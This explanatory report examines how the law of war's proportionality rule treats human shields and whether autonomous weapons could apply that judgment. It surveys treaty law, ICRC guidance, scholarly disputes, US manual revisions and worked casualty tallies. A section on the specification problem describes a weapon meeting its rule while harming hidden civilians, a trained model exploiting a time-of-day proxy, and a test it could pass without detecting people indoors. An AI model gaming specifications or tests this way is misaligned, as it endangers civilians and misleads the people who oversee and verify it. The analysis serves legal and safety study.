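# Human Shields and Proportionality in Autonomous Weapons: Can the Judgment Be Specified, Learned or Verified?

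## The proportionality rule, human shields and what a weapon would have to be told

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A human shield is a civilian or other protected person whose presence someone uses to keep an enemy from attacking a military target. Lawyers disagree about which shields count in the proportionality comparison and whether they count in full. Autonomous weapon systems select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Designers and commanders would therefore have to settle in advance, in a form that a machine can apply, a judgment that people have so far made case by case.

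Suppose a rocket launcher sits on the roof of an apartment building. Its crew has locked two families into their top-floor flats so that the enemy will hesitate to fire. A dozen people from elsewhere in the city have come to sit in the stairwell to shield the launcher. Residents on the lower floors do not know it exists. An enemy commander has a weapon that would destroy the launcher and probably bring down part of the building. This mix of civilians is realistic. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) notes that some civilians may shield a target voluntarily, while many are coerced or perhaps unaware of what is happening.

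### The rules that govern the strike

The rule of distinction limits what the commander may aim at. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, lists the lawful targets as combatants, other fighters, military objectives and civilians who directly participate in hostilities. Such civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they participate. The launcher is a lawful target, but the families on the top floor and the people cooking supper are not.

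If distinction were the only rule, the commander could destroy the launcher whatever happened to the building. The proportionality rule adds a limit. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits "an attack which may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life" where that loss "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Injuries to civilians and damage to civilian property count as well as deaths, singly or together. Some states have never joined the treaty, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck studied customary law (rules that bind states through their general practice) and found the same rule in force for wars between states and for internal conflicts.

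The attacker must take precautions even when the expected harm is not excessive. This means doing everything feasible to check that the target is military, choosing weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, giving a warning if circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Here that might mean using a smaller warhead or waiting until the crew moves the launcher. In its report of an expert meeting on proportionality, the ICRC treats the two requirements as cumulative, so incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. A strike that kills one resident for a large military gain may therefore still break the law if waiting an hour would have spared that person without any military disadvantage.

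An attacker judges proportionality before a strike, using the information reasonably available at the time to forecast both the civilian harm and the military advantage. If the commander had good reason to believe a building was empty, but forty people were in the basement, their deaths do not by themselves make the strike disproportionate. An attack that the commander expected to kill forty people for a trivial gain was unlawful at launch, even if the warhead failed to explode. This is a problem for training or testing a machine on past strikes, because even a complete record of what they did would not establish which were proportionate.

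Civilian harm and military advantage also lack a common unit. The harm consists of deaths, injuries and ruined homes, which are themselves hard to add together, while the advantage may be rockets that the crew will never fire or ground that troops can then cross. The treaty provides no way to convert one into the other and no ratio at which harm becomes "excessive". Military lawyers have interpreted the word as anything from harm that would shock the conscience to harm that is simply unreasonable.

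### How people become shields

Article 51(7) of the Protocol forbids the parties to use the presence or movements of civilians to protect military objectives. Under Article 51(8), the attacker must still meet its duties when the other side breaks that ban. The ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields*, part of its work on customary law, makes intention central to its definition, which requires someone to deliberately bring civilians and military objectives together, with the specific aim of preventing an attack.

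The most familiar human shields are people forced into the role. *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts* (Bouchié de Belle, 2008) recounts how Serbian forces chained UN observers to military objectives in 1995 to deter air strikes, and how Iraq placed foreign hostages near dams, oil refineries and steel mills during the 1991 Gulf War.

Fighters can also use civilians as shields without moving them, by putting a launcher or a command post in an inhabited building. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Human Shields* calls this "passive" shielding, and calls moving civilians to the target "active" shielding. Like people held at a target by force, the residents are involuntary shields, even if they do nothing and don't know the target is there.

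Voluntary human shields choose to stand at the target. Serbian civilians did so on the bridges of Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign in 1999. Peace activists travelled to Iraq in 2003, where the government encouraged them to stand at or near military targets. Bouchié de Belle notes that they had come mainly to protect civilian property and soon left.

Perugini and Gordon (2017), in *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Perspectives on Human Shields*, point out that these categories come from legal commentary rather than the treaties. The commentary tends to add a category of "proximate" shields, people who acquire the label just by going on living where the fighting is. Gordon and Perugini (2021) searched major English-language newspapers from November 2015 to October 2016 and found 1,221 articles that mentioned human shields. The articles referred to seven voluntary shields, 9,456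 involuntary shields and 3,354,800 proximate ones. For each incident, the count took the largest figure that any article gave, so it is better evidence of how freely people use the term than of how often fighters use civilians as shields. Gordon and Perugini worry that an attacker who describes a whole city's population as shields can relax the proportionality calculation and blame the enemy for the deaths.

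Whether the residents at supper are involuntary shields depends on the crew's intention. They are if the crew chose this roof because people live under it. If the crew chose it for its field of fire, the residents are simply civilians near a target. A camera above the building would record the same picture in both cases.

### Autonomous weapons and what they attack

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) uses a working definition of autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, after activation, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, and in November 2026 a UN conference fell short of a mandate for a treaty on such weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

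A target profile triggers the strike. It is a generalized set of sensor readings, such as the shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the individual object it will hit, and usually cannot know exactly when or where the strike will happen. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since whoever steps or drives on a mine sets it off.

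A decision support system, by contrast, advises people on targeting, for example by proposing a target or estimating casualties, and applies no force itself. An officer advised about the apartment building still decides about that building and can ask who is inside. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon over a whole district has to judge earlier and for the whole district. In the ICRC's view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active. If the weapon finds the launcher two hours later, the volunteers may have arrived by then.

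Militaries do not generally use autonomous weapons in places like this. According to the ICRC, the typical targets are missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Where the weapons are used, civilians are mostly absent or kept out by barriers, and a human operator can nearly always intervene. Landmines are the major exception, and their consequences led most states to ban anti-personnel mines. But the ICRC also sees militaries investing in autonomous weapons for a wider range of targets and situations. These weapons include loitering munitions, which wait over an area until a target appears.

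A rocket launcher would be a comparatively easy target to describe, because it is a military object however it is being used and few civilian objects look like it. A designer could write an excellent target profile for it that contained nothing about the people in the stairwell. The ICRC's answer is to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.

### The specification problem

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough for engineers to build the system and test whether it complies. The specification problem arises when a system meets its specification but still doesn't do what the people who wrote the specification wanted. This is different from a malfunction, and more reliable hardware does not fix it.

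The ICRC gives an example, although it does not use the term. Suppose enemy soldiers travel in converted utility trucks and a designer writes a target profile for trucks of that shape. Civilians fleeing in similar trucks could trigger the weapon, which would then strike people the designer meant to spare, even though the sensors worked and the match was correct. The ICRC makes the same point about surrender. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder a rifle and fire.

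In the apartment building example, the gap could appear in a written rule. The rule might forbid a strike whenever thermal cameras detect more than five people within fifty metres. Because the residents are behind concrete, the cameras would detect only the three crew members, and the weapon would fire in full compliance with the rule.

A designer might give up on written rules and instead train a model on the past decisions of experienced officers, rewarding it for agreeing with them. If the officers had mostly refused daytime strikes because the streets were full, the model could score well by relying on the time of day. It could then approve a strike on the apartment building at three in the morning, when everyone is at home. It would also learn the officers' mistakes.

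A test can fail in the same way. An acceptance standard might require 99 per cent correct answers on a thousand simulated scenes. If the human shields stand in the open in every scene, a system that cannot detect people indoors can pass.

Whether a better specification could close the gap is disputed. Bruun and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022, report that states seem to agree that IHL does not prohibit people from using autonomous functions to support, and even carry out, aspects of these judgments. But the participants thought there were limits, and one reason they gave was that some rules call for context-based judgments that nobody can translate into technical indicators. This is an informed legal opinion, and the workshop did not test any system. The ICRC says something similar about formulas, but it is discussing how to determine a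 person's status (for instance, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities), not how to weigh harm against advantage. Proportionality involves several questions, and the participants' claim could be right about some and wrong about others.

### The parts of the judgment

For the apartment building, a commander or a machine would need answers to at least these six questions.

| Question | At the apartment building | Kind of question |
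|---|---|---|
| Who is present? | How many people are inside, and who would be hurt | Fact now, prediction for the moment of the strike |
| Why are they there? | Locked in, volunteering or unaware | Fact, but largely about intentions |
| Do they count? | Whether the volunteers belong in the tally of civilian harm | Question of law, resting on a value judgment where the law is unsettled |
| How much do they count? | Full weight or some discount | Value judgment |
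| Against what advantage? | What the loss of the launcher would do to the enemy | Prediction, once someone has fixed the frame |
| What is excessive? | How much expected harm is too much for that gain | Value judgment |

The factual questions can also be hard. Counting people through concrete is difficult, and the prediction has to include foreseeable indirect harm, such as what follows if the strike cuts the water supply to the street. Motive is even harder to establish. The ICRC gives the case of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft is direct participation in hostilities if the thief wants to help the enemy, but not if the thief only wants money, and an observer would see the same act either way. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law goes further on human shields. It says that commanders should not be the ones to decide whether someone acted freely, and that only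 a case-by-case analysis after the event can establish this, whereas a weapon would need the answer before the strike.

Assessing military advantage is mostly a matter of prediction, but someone must first decide how much of the operation to include. Several states hold that advantage must be judged for the attack as a whole, not for its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts a version of this for strikes that belong together, such as strikes on separate radars in an assault on one air-defence system, provided that the whole is a finite event with defined limits. Destroying a launcher may achieve little on its own, but a great deal if it is one of twenty destroyed an hour before an advance that depends on silencing them all. No sensor on the weapon can determine whether to assess the strike alone or as part of the larger operation.

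Observation cannot settle the remaining questions, and their answers change the result even when everything else is certain. Suppose a perfect forecast gives three deaths among the locked-in families, four among the volunteers and five among the other residents. The expected toll is twelve if everyone counts in full, ten if a volunteer counts for half, and eight if volunteers do not count at all. Someone has to choose one of these figures before a weapon can compare it with the value of the launcher.

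## Legal sources on whether and how human shields count

The law clearly prohibits fighters from using human shields, but it gives much less guidance to an attacker who finds them at a target. Only one treaty provision, Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, addresses that attacker directly, and it does not specify which of the people present to count or how much weight to give them. Lawyers have proposed competing interpretations, and for the same attack the highest calculated toll can be more than twice the lowest.

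### The ban on using shields

The 1949 Geneva Conventions protect particular groups from being used as shields. Article 23 of the Third Convention forbids a captor to use the presence of prisoners of war to make a place immune from military operations. Article 28 of the Fourth Convention gives the same protection to civilians who are in the hands of a party to the conflict and are not its nationals. This excludes a government's own citizens, who are the people most likely to live near its launchers.

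Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I protects all civilians. Schmitt (2008), in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, reads it as covering both passive and active shielding, and in either case the party must intend to shield something. Troops who retreat along a road crowded with refugees do not break the rule just by being near them, but they do if they mix with the refugees to avoid attack. Behaviour sometimes reveals the intention. Human Rights Watch reported that Iraqi fighters in 2003 regularly veered towards civilian vehicles when American attack helicopters appeared.

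Article 58 adds a weaker duty that does not depend on intention. Parties must, to the maximum extent feasible, try to move civilians away from military objectives and avoid placing those objectives in densely populated areas. The launcher crew on the apartment roof could breach Article 58 even if they chose the roof only for its field of fire. Unlike using the residents as shields, that breach would not be a war crime.

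Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on internal conflicts, has no specific rule on human shields because the negotiators left out a proposed one. But Rule 97 of the ICRC's study of customary law bans their use in both international and internal conflicts. Customary law matters here because the United States and Israel have joined neither Additional Protocol I nor II. Schmitt considers the customary ban beyond dispute.

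The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes the use of human shields a war crime in international armed conflicts under Article 8(2)(b)(xxiii). A prosecutor must prove that the accused intended to shield a military objective or to help or hinder military operations. The earlier tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had no such charge and dealt with shielding under other charges. In the Blaškić case, for example, the judges treated the use of villagers to protect a military headquarters as inhuman and cruel treatment.

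The Statute's separate crime for attackers, in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), requires the expected civilian harm to be "clearly excessive", while Additional Protocol I forbids harm that is merely excessive. The legal scholar Adil Haque (2016), in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual*, warns against confusing a rule for judges with a rule for soldiers. A court may have to acquit a commander whose attack was excessive but not clearly so, even though the attack was unlawful. A designer who built the criminal standard into a weapon would authorise such attacks.

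### What Article 51(8) settles

Article 51(8) provides that a violation by one side "shall not release the Parties to the conflict from their legal obligations" towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The attacker therefore still has these obligations towards the families on the top floor, even though the crew broke the law by locking them in.

Article 51(8) does not define which civilians are owed these duties. Civilians who directly participate in hostilities lose their protection from attack, so if volunteering as a shield counts as direct participation, the attacker does not owe these duties to voluntary shields. The article also does not specify how much weight a shield's death carries or whether the enemy's crime may affect the judgment of what is excessive. Supporters of giving shields' deaths less weight argue that they comply with the article because they still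 apply the proportionality rule and disagree only about how to apply it.

Schmitt notes that experts dispute whether Article 51(8) reflects customary law, so it is debatable whether the rule binds states outside the Protocol.

### People forced to act as shields

The ICRC, Schmitt and Haque count coerced shields in full, and Schmitt describes this as the apparently dominant view among experts. His main reason is that the protections belong to individual civilians, so a party that breaks the law can forfeit its own claims but not theirs. He finds little precedent in IHL for a person losing protection because of someone else's violation. The nearest exception is the law of reprisals, which lets a party break a rule to force its enemy back into compliance, but Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilians.

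Haque reaches the same result from the wording of the proportionality rule, which compares only civilian harm and military advantage. The crew's crime doesn't make the families' deaths less harmful or the launcher more valuable. Haque also rejects the idea that blaming the crew leaves less blame for the commander who attacks, because the crew is responsible for locking the families in and the commander is responsible for choosing to kill them.

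On the other side, the Israeli law professor Yoram Dinstein accepts that proportionality still applies but argues that the test of excessive harm "must be relaxed". In the passage that Schmitt quotes, Dinstein reasons that shielding will inevitably raise civilian casualties, and that the law gives no state the power to block an otherwise legitimate attack by putting civilians in harm's way. The United Kingdom's 2004 military manual similarly allows the enemy's unlawful activity to be taken into account in considering whether the loss "was proportionate", and elsewhere calls the placing of civilians near a target a factor in the attackers' favour. Even the ICRC's 1999 model manual for armed forces entitles an attacking commander to take the defender's actions into account, though none of these texts gives a number for how much those actions should count.

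The closest legal analogy is the munitions worker. Nearly all commentators treat arms factory workers as civilians who are not directly participating in hostilities, but several think their deaths at work weigh less in the proportionality assessment because they are serving the armed forces inside a military objective. The analogy fits coerced shields poorly, because a factory worker has usually accepted a job that supports the war, while the families on the top floor are there only because they failed to escape.

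Haque also doubts that the British manual supports a discount. The phrase "was proportionate" is in the past tense, and it resembles an earlier passage by A.P.V. Rogers, the manual's general editor, about what a tribunal should weigh when it reviews an attack. The text may therefore be advice to judges rather than permission for an officer planning a strike. This reading is plausible for that sentence but fits the manual's other passage less easily, because that passage refers to the legality of attacks without limiting itself to past ones. On either reading, the manual gives no reasoning from which a programmer could derive a weight.

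Schmitt objects that the discount compensates the attacker for the enemy's crime but does nothing for the people the crime endangers. Those people are often the ones IHL is most meant to protect, such as children or members of a persecuted ethnic group. A discount would also add another unknown to a comparison that officers already make partly by instinct.

As a compromise, Schmitt proposes counting coerced shields in full but allowing the attack when it remains uncertain whether the harm would be excessive. He concedes that this would reduce civilians' protection in practice. It would also be an odd instruction to give a machine, because engineers would have to define when the system's own judgment is uncertain, and the system would then be permitted to fire in those cases if shields were present.

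The most permissive position is that harm to shields never makes an attack disproportionate. Critics read the first edition of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual (June 2015) as taking this position. The manual argued that a rule allowing shields to prohibit attacks would "perversely encourage the use of human shields" and let one side's violations increase the other side's obligations. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, defended the passage as correct, if unsettling, in Just Security's *A Squarable Circle?* (2016) and traced it to an old maxim that nobody should gain legal rights by doing wrong. The argument's weakness is that the right at stake belongs to the hostage, who did no wrong.

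Dunlap also suggested that a commander could count every shield and still reach a similar result by treating the discouragement of future shielding as part of the strike's military advantage, so that a larger toll would no longer be excessive. Haque replies that only concrete and direct advantages count, which rules out speculation about how a discount might deter future shielding. Dunlap does require a reasonable expectation that the enemy will change its behaviour and that more civilians will survive as a result. Whether attacks on shielded targets have that effect is a strategic question, separate from what the treaty allows.

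### People who volunteer

Lawyers disagree about whether to count voluntary shields at all. If a volunteer directly participates in hostilities, the attacker need not count that person in the proportionality comparison or take precautions to spare them, and could even target them.

Schmitt argues that everyone who deliberately shields a military target is a direct participant in hostilities. He reasons that if volunteers kept their full protection, a party could make any target immune by gathering enough of them. They would defend it better than armed civilians could, because a pilot can accept the danger from an anti-aircraft gun and attack anyway, but cannot lawfully accept a disproportionate number of civilian deaths. The Israeli Supreme Court took the same view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which distinguished people who freely choose to shield fighters from people whom terrorists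 force to do so. A 2006 expert manual on internal conflicts, which Schmitt co-wrote, reaches this conclusion for "almost all circumstances".

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch argued that human shields remain civilians and that an attacker must weigh their deaths like those of any other civilians. It compared them to munitions workers, who also contribute to a state's capacity for war without posing a direct risk to the opposing forces.

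The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation falls between these positions. An act must meet three requirements to count as direct participation. It must be likely to cause harm that reaches a certain threshold, such as harm to the enemy's military operations. It must cause that harm directly. And it must be meant to support one party to the conflict against another, which the ICRC calls "belligerent nexus".

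In the ICRC's view, whether voluntary shields are directly participating in hostilities depends on direct causation. Volunteers who physically obstruct an operation can meet this requirement, but those who stay at a target and rely on the attacker's conscience or legal obligations to stop the attack do not. The dozen volunteers in the apartment stairwell present no physical obstacle to a missile, so they would count in full in the proportionality assessment. If they linked arms to stop soldiers from climbing the stairs and seizing the launcher, they could be direct participants. A weapon applying this test would need information about both the volunteers' actions and the kind of attack.

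Schmitt has criticised the distinction between physical and legal obstacles as having no basis in treaties or in less formal legal texts. Some experts think a legal obstacle should be enough, so volunteers would be participating in hostilities if their presence would otherwise make the attack disproportionate. To apply that test, an attacker must first include the volunteers in the expected civilian toll. If the toll is excessive, they become participants and the attacker removes them from the calculation. Volunteers too few to affect the strike's legality would stay in it. Haque takes a narrower view than the ICRC and requires a physical obstacle that is an integral part of a military operation likely to directly cause serious harm.

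Schmitt accepts two uncomfortable consequences of treating every volunteer as a participant. The defending party would not violate the ban on human shields by encouraging volunteers, because civilians lose the protection of that ban while they participate. Attackers could also lawfully target the volunteers. Schmitt answers that attackers would have little reason to waste weapons on unarmed people or to invite the publicity. These practical considerations restrain human commanders, but they would restrain a machine only if someone programmed them in.

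### When the attacker cannot tell

These distinctions depend on motives that an attacker may be unable to discover. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. Schmitt argues that an attacker should likewise presume that people are not shielding a target if this is unclear, and that shields are involuntary if their willingness is unclear. He never treats children as voluntary shields, because they cannot legally form the necessary intention.

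In Schmitt's view, civilians who stay near a target are voluntary shields only if they stay to complicate the enemy's operations. Villagers do not meet that test if they stay because they are too frail to travel, because the road is dangerous or because they want to protect their homes.

Apparent consent, even if recorded, does not settle whether someone is a voluntary shield. In 2005 the Israeli Supreme Court reviewed the army's "early warning" procedure, under which soldiers asked Palestinian residents to approach a house and urge wanted people inside to surrender. Army orders prohibited force and threats against residents who refused. The Court still found the procedure unlawful, partly because a resident facing an occupying army might not feel free to refuse. Schmitt concludes that apparent volunteers deserve close examination wherever a party has as much control over them as an occupying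 army has over residents.

The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Schmitt's standard is whether the doubt would make a reasonable soldier in the same circumstances hesitate. In the British view, the presumption applies only when the doubt is substantial. *Naval War College situation* (Schmitt, 2024) describes how a workshop of military lawyers and academics approached a related problem, in which intelligence gave a 30 per cent chance that an important enemy commander would spend the night in a particular garage. The workshop reasoned that an attacker could arguably treat the garage as a military objective because the commander was such a valuable target. On that reasoning, the confidence an attacker needs depends on what the attack could achieve, so a designer could not simply set one figure for every strike.

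Haque and Dunlap agree that attackers will rarely know why people are at a target, but they draw opposite conclusions. Haque considers the view that an attacker may discount voluntary shields only on decisive evidence of their motives. Such evidence is hardly ever available, so in practice everyone would count in full. Dunlap argues that nobody can expect a nineteen-year-old soldier to analyze people's psychology in combat, and that the law should judge civilians by what they do. He compares coerced shields to conscripts, whom the enemy may attack even though they never chose to fight.

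The ICRC's guidance partly supports Dunlap. Under the guidance, civilians forced to participate in hostilities may lose their protection from direct attack, unless they have been completely deprived of their physical freedom of action, as when fighters hold shields in front of them in close combat. People in that position keep their protection and count in the proportionality assessment. Dunlap doubts that a soldier could recognise that degree of coercion. A rule that ignored it would be easier to apply, but it would allow attackers to aim lawfully at hostages, which is a serious drawback.

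### The US manual from 2015 to 2023

The Pentagon has changed its position on human shields and on whether to presume that people are civilians when their status is in doubt. Its 2015 manual appeared to exclude all shields from the proportionality limit, even those who did not know they were being used as shields. It also denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Haque and other lawyers objected that excluding shields would remove an important protection from many, perhaps most, civilians in cities such as Mosul and Aleppo.

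In November 2016 Jennifer O'Connor, the department's General Counsel, announced a clarifying revision. In the text of her speech that Dunlap quotes, she said that neither voluntary nor involuntary shields would be considered direct participants. The revision published that December did not go that far. It deleted the disputed paragraph and, as Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016) reports, required commanders to count shields as civilians and take feasible precautions for them unless they were directly participating. But it allowed commanders to find, on the facts of a case, that volunteers were participating, and it listed the enemy's use of voluntary shields as a factor in assessing whether an attack was legal.

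The new text was better for coerced shields, but it did not set a clear rule. Haque pointed out that it could mean either that volunteering is itself direct participation or that volunteers lose protection only if they also do something else, such as carrying ammunition. The manual referred readers to its general discussion of participation, which did not mention shields. It also applied the discount expressly to volunteers, so readers had to infer that coerced shields should not be discounted.

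The Pentagon's explanations made its position less clear. An official told Dunlap that the department had not abandoned the idea behind the deleted paragraph. An official also told him that it was not trying to distinguish legally between voluntary and involuntary shields, although the revised text used the word "voluntary". The new footnotes quoted older material favourable to attackers, including the British manual, but officials said readers should not assume the department agreed with everything in the footnotes. A programmer given this manual as a specification could not tell which of its statements were binding.

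The third update, in July 2023, concerned doubt about whether a target is protected. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* carried the announcement, which described a revised section on assessing information before attacks and a new one on verifying targets. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) calls the departure from the manual's earlier denial of such a presumption the most striking feature of the update. It also cites law-of-war scholars Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who point out that this presumption applies from the outset, whereas the rule in Additional Protocol I applies only once there is doubt. The American text may therefore restrict attackers more than the treaty does. *DoD's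 law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a well-intended mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters.

The 2023 presumption concerns whom an attacker may target, not how to weigh a shield, and the revised manual still leaves participation by volunteers to case-by-case judgment. The manual does not appear to have been revised again in 2025 or 2026. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a civilian-protection programme that had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Ending the programme did not change the legal test, but commanders may now have less information when they apply it.

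### Fifty civilians on a bridge

Participants in Schmitt's 2024 workshop considered a case in which the main positions on volunteers agree. They included military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, who spoke for themselves rather than their governments. In the case, two invented countries, Tanaka and Gregoria, are at war. Tanakan forces hold the west side of a city. Gregorian forces are gathering across the river to retake it, and a suspension bridge is their only way in. Tanaka plans to seize the bridge and, if necessary, destroy it.

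About fifty Gregorian civilians are standing on the bridge, blocking all four lanes. They are not violent, but they refuse to move because they want to stop Tanaka's operation. Nothing indicates that the Gregorian military sent them, but it has taken advantage of their presence to advance and is preparing to attack across the bridge.

The bridge is a lawful target because of its location, since denying Gregoria its only route would stop or delay the assault. The fifty civilians are voluntary shields because they chose to be there to obstruct the attack. Most of the workshop's participants thought that all voluntary shields directly participate in hostilities, which would include these fifty. They also meet the ICRC's stricter test, because they physically block Tanakan forces. Schmitt notes that the ICRC uses this kind of case as an example of direct participation. The American approach,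 which looks at the whole context, leads to the same conclusion.

All fifty are therefore excluded from the proportionality assessment, and Tanaka has no legal duty to take precautions for them. If ten other civilians are fishing under the bridge, the expected toll is ten, not sixty. Tanaka could legally attack the fifty directly, although the analysis assumes that Tanaka mainly wants to clear the bridge.

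This agreement depends on facts that the scenario takes as given. If soldiers had forced twenty of the people onto the bridge, those twenty would count, as would a family caught in the crowd while trying to leave the city. The type of attack may matter too. The civilians block troops who want to cross or seize the bridge, but they would not physically block a bomb dropped on it. If Tanaka planned only an air strike, the ICRC's test would offer a much weaker basis for excluding them, while Schmitt's view would still exclude all fifty.

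A protester who gives up and walks home counts again in the proportionality assessment, so a decision to exclude the crowd could be right when a commander activated an autonomous weapon but wrong by the time the weapon reached the bridge.

### One attack, four counts

The positions differ on volunteers who obstruct nothing. Suppose an air strike on a command post is expected to kill fifteen people: six bystanders, four people whom fighters have forced to stay, and five volunteers sitting inside in the hope of deterring the attack. Assume for now that the attacker is certain of all this.

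| Position | Bystanders | Coerced shields | Passive volunteers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts in full (the ICRC's test; Haque) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Volunteers are participants, coerced shields count in full (Schmitt) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Volunteers are participants, coerced shields count for half (illustration of a discount) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| No shields count (critics' reading of the 2015 US manual) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

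The total of eight depends on giving coerced shields half weight, which no author prescribes. Any other discount would fit the legal texts equally well and give a total between six and ten. In general, the count is 6 + 4*c* + 5*v*, where *c* is the weight of a coerced shield and *v* the weight of a volunteer. The 2016 American text appears to set *c* at one but allows *v* to range from zero to one, depending on what the commander finds and how much the enemy's responsibility matters, so it could support any total from ten to fifteen.

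Dinstein's proposal does not quite fit the table, because it relaxes the standard of excessive harm without giving each shield a lower weight. Suppose a commander considers eight deaths the most that the target could justify. The law sets no such limit, and the casualty cut-off values that some armed forces use are a matter of policy. If coerced shields are given half weight, the attack in the table just meets the limit. Counting them in full but relaxing the limit to ten also permits the attack, though the two methods can give different results in other cases.

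If there are nine bystanders and one coerced shield, the discounted toll is nine and a half, which is over the limit of eight, so the attack is forbidden. Under the relaxed limit of ten, it is allowed. A looser standard makes it easier to kill bystanders as well as shields, which is hard to justify by the enemy's use of shields. A designer asked to implement "a discount" would have to find out whether that meant giving shields less weight or raising the limit.

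In practice the attacker may know only that fifteen people are in the building. Schmitt's presumptions would then add the five volunteers back, raising his total from ten to fifteen. The half-weight total would also become fifteen if the attacker could not establish that anyone was acting as a shield. The 2015 manual offered no such default because it rejected the presumption of civilian status. It also rejected the idea that shields could limit an attack.

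## Moral and strategic arguments about giving shields less weight

The legal texts do not specify how much weight a human shield's death should carry, so people who want to give it less than full weight must defend this on moral or strategic grounds. They argue that the blame belongs to whoever placed the shields, that some shields accepted the danger, or that full weight encourages fighters to use more shields. A designer who programmed a weapon to give shields less weight would be relying on at least one of these arguments, even if the specification did not state it.

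### Blame

If fighters lock a family into a flat below a rocket launcher and a missile kills the family, the fighters bear much of the blame, as almost everyone agrees. Proponents of the responsibility argument go further and conclude that the attacker may count the family's deaths for less, or ignore them. The philosopher Daniel Statman argues that countries "must be exempted from the requirement to consider the harm" to civilians whom the enemy cynically uses as shields. The philosopher Jeff McMahan quotes and rejects this view in *Moral Responsibility for the Scarcity of Healthcare in Gaza* (2025).

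McMahan's main reply is that one person's responsibility for a crime need not reduce another's. Someone who pressures an attacker into committing a crime may make the attacker less blameworthy. But someone who lures a victim to a place where a known enemy will find and attack him becomes responsible without making the attacker any less so. McMahan thinks an army that kills civilians in response to an enemy's crime is usually in the second attacker's position.

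McMahan allows an exception when the enemy's wrongdoing makes it morally obligatory to kill innocent people. If the Allies had been obliged to destroy a vital Nazi target, and could not do so without killing some civilians, the Nazis alone would have been responsible for those deaths. But this exception cannot justify giving shields less weight, because the attack could be obligatory only if it was already proportionate, and judging that requires counting the civilians first.

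He also uses an imagined case to separate blame from permission. A murderer who intends to kill one person hides among fifty innocent bystanders. A third party can stop him only with a grenade that would kill most or all of the fifty. McMahan thinks it is obvious that she may not throw it, and that it makes no difference whether the murderer chose the crowd as cover. The example is effective against giving shields no weight but less effective against a partial discount, because even at half weight the fifty would count as twenty-five deaths to save one life. To rule out any discount, McMahan needs his broader principle that wrongfully using an innocent person does not weaken the victim's rights against anyone else.

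The philosopher Seth Lazar reached a similar conclusion in *On Human Shields* (Boston Review, 2014), where he considers a comparison with hostages. If one side threatens to kill hostages unless the other withdraws, and then kills them, the deaths result from the threatening side's own later decision. Many people would therefore give those deaths less weight in deciding whether to keep fighting. With shields, the attack causes the deaths without any later decision by the enemy.

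Lazar also objects that the responsibility argument would apply to far too many people. An army that believes its cause is just must hold the enemy partly responsible for every civilian death in the war, since the enemy gave it cause to fight. If that responsibility reduced the weight of a death, bystanders' deaths would count for less too, just as shields' would. A supporter of giving shields less weight could answer that locking a family in a flat is a more specific wrong than starting a war. That seems right, but although it is a reason to punish the fighters more severely, it does not explain why the family's lives should count for less.

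Criminal law supports the discount less than it appears to. Artz (2012), in *A Chink in the Armor*, points out that when a police officer shoots a hostage, the law normally holds the hostage-taker liable. But that rule determines whom a court punishes afterwards, and an officer deciding whether to fire still has to consider the hostage's life.

### Consent

Consent is a better reason for a discount because it depends on something the shields did. An adult who walks into a command post to protect it, knowing that the enemy may bomb it, has less ground for complaint than a neighbour killed at home by the same bomb. But the volunteer accepted only a risk of death, and may have expected the attacker to hold back. The argument also gives no basis for deciding whether the death should count for half, a tenth or nothing.

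Most human shields have not consented to the role, and small children cannot. Someone who shelters in a building because fighters said it was a clinic has not agreed to protect a command post, and neither have residents who stay at home because they have nowhere else to go. Even apparent volunteers may have other motives. Artz notes that civilians who gathered at palaces in Baghdad during the 1991 Gulf War were offered food.

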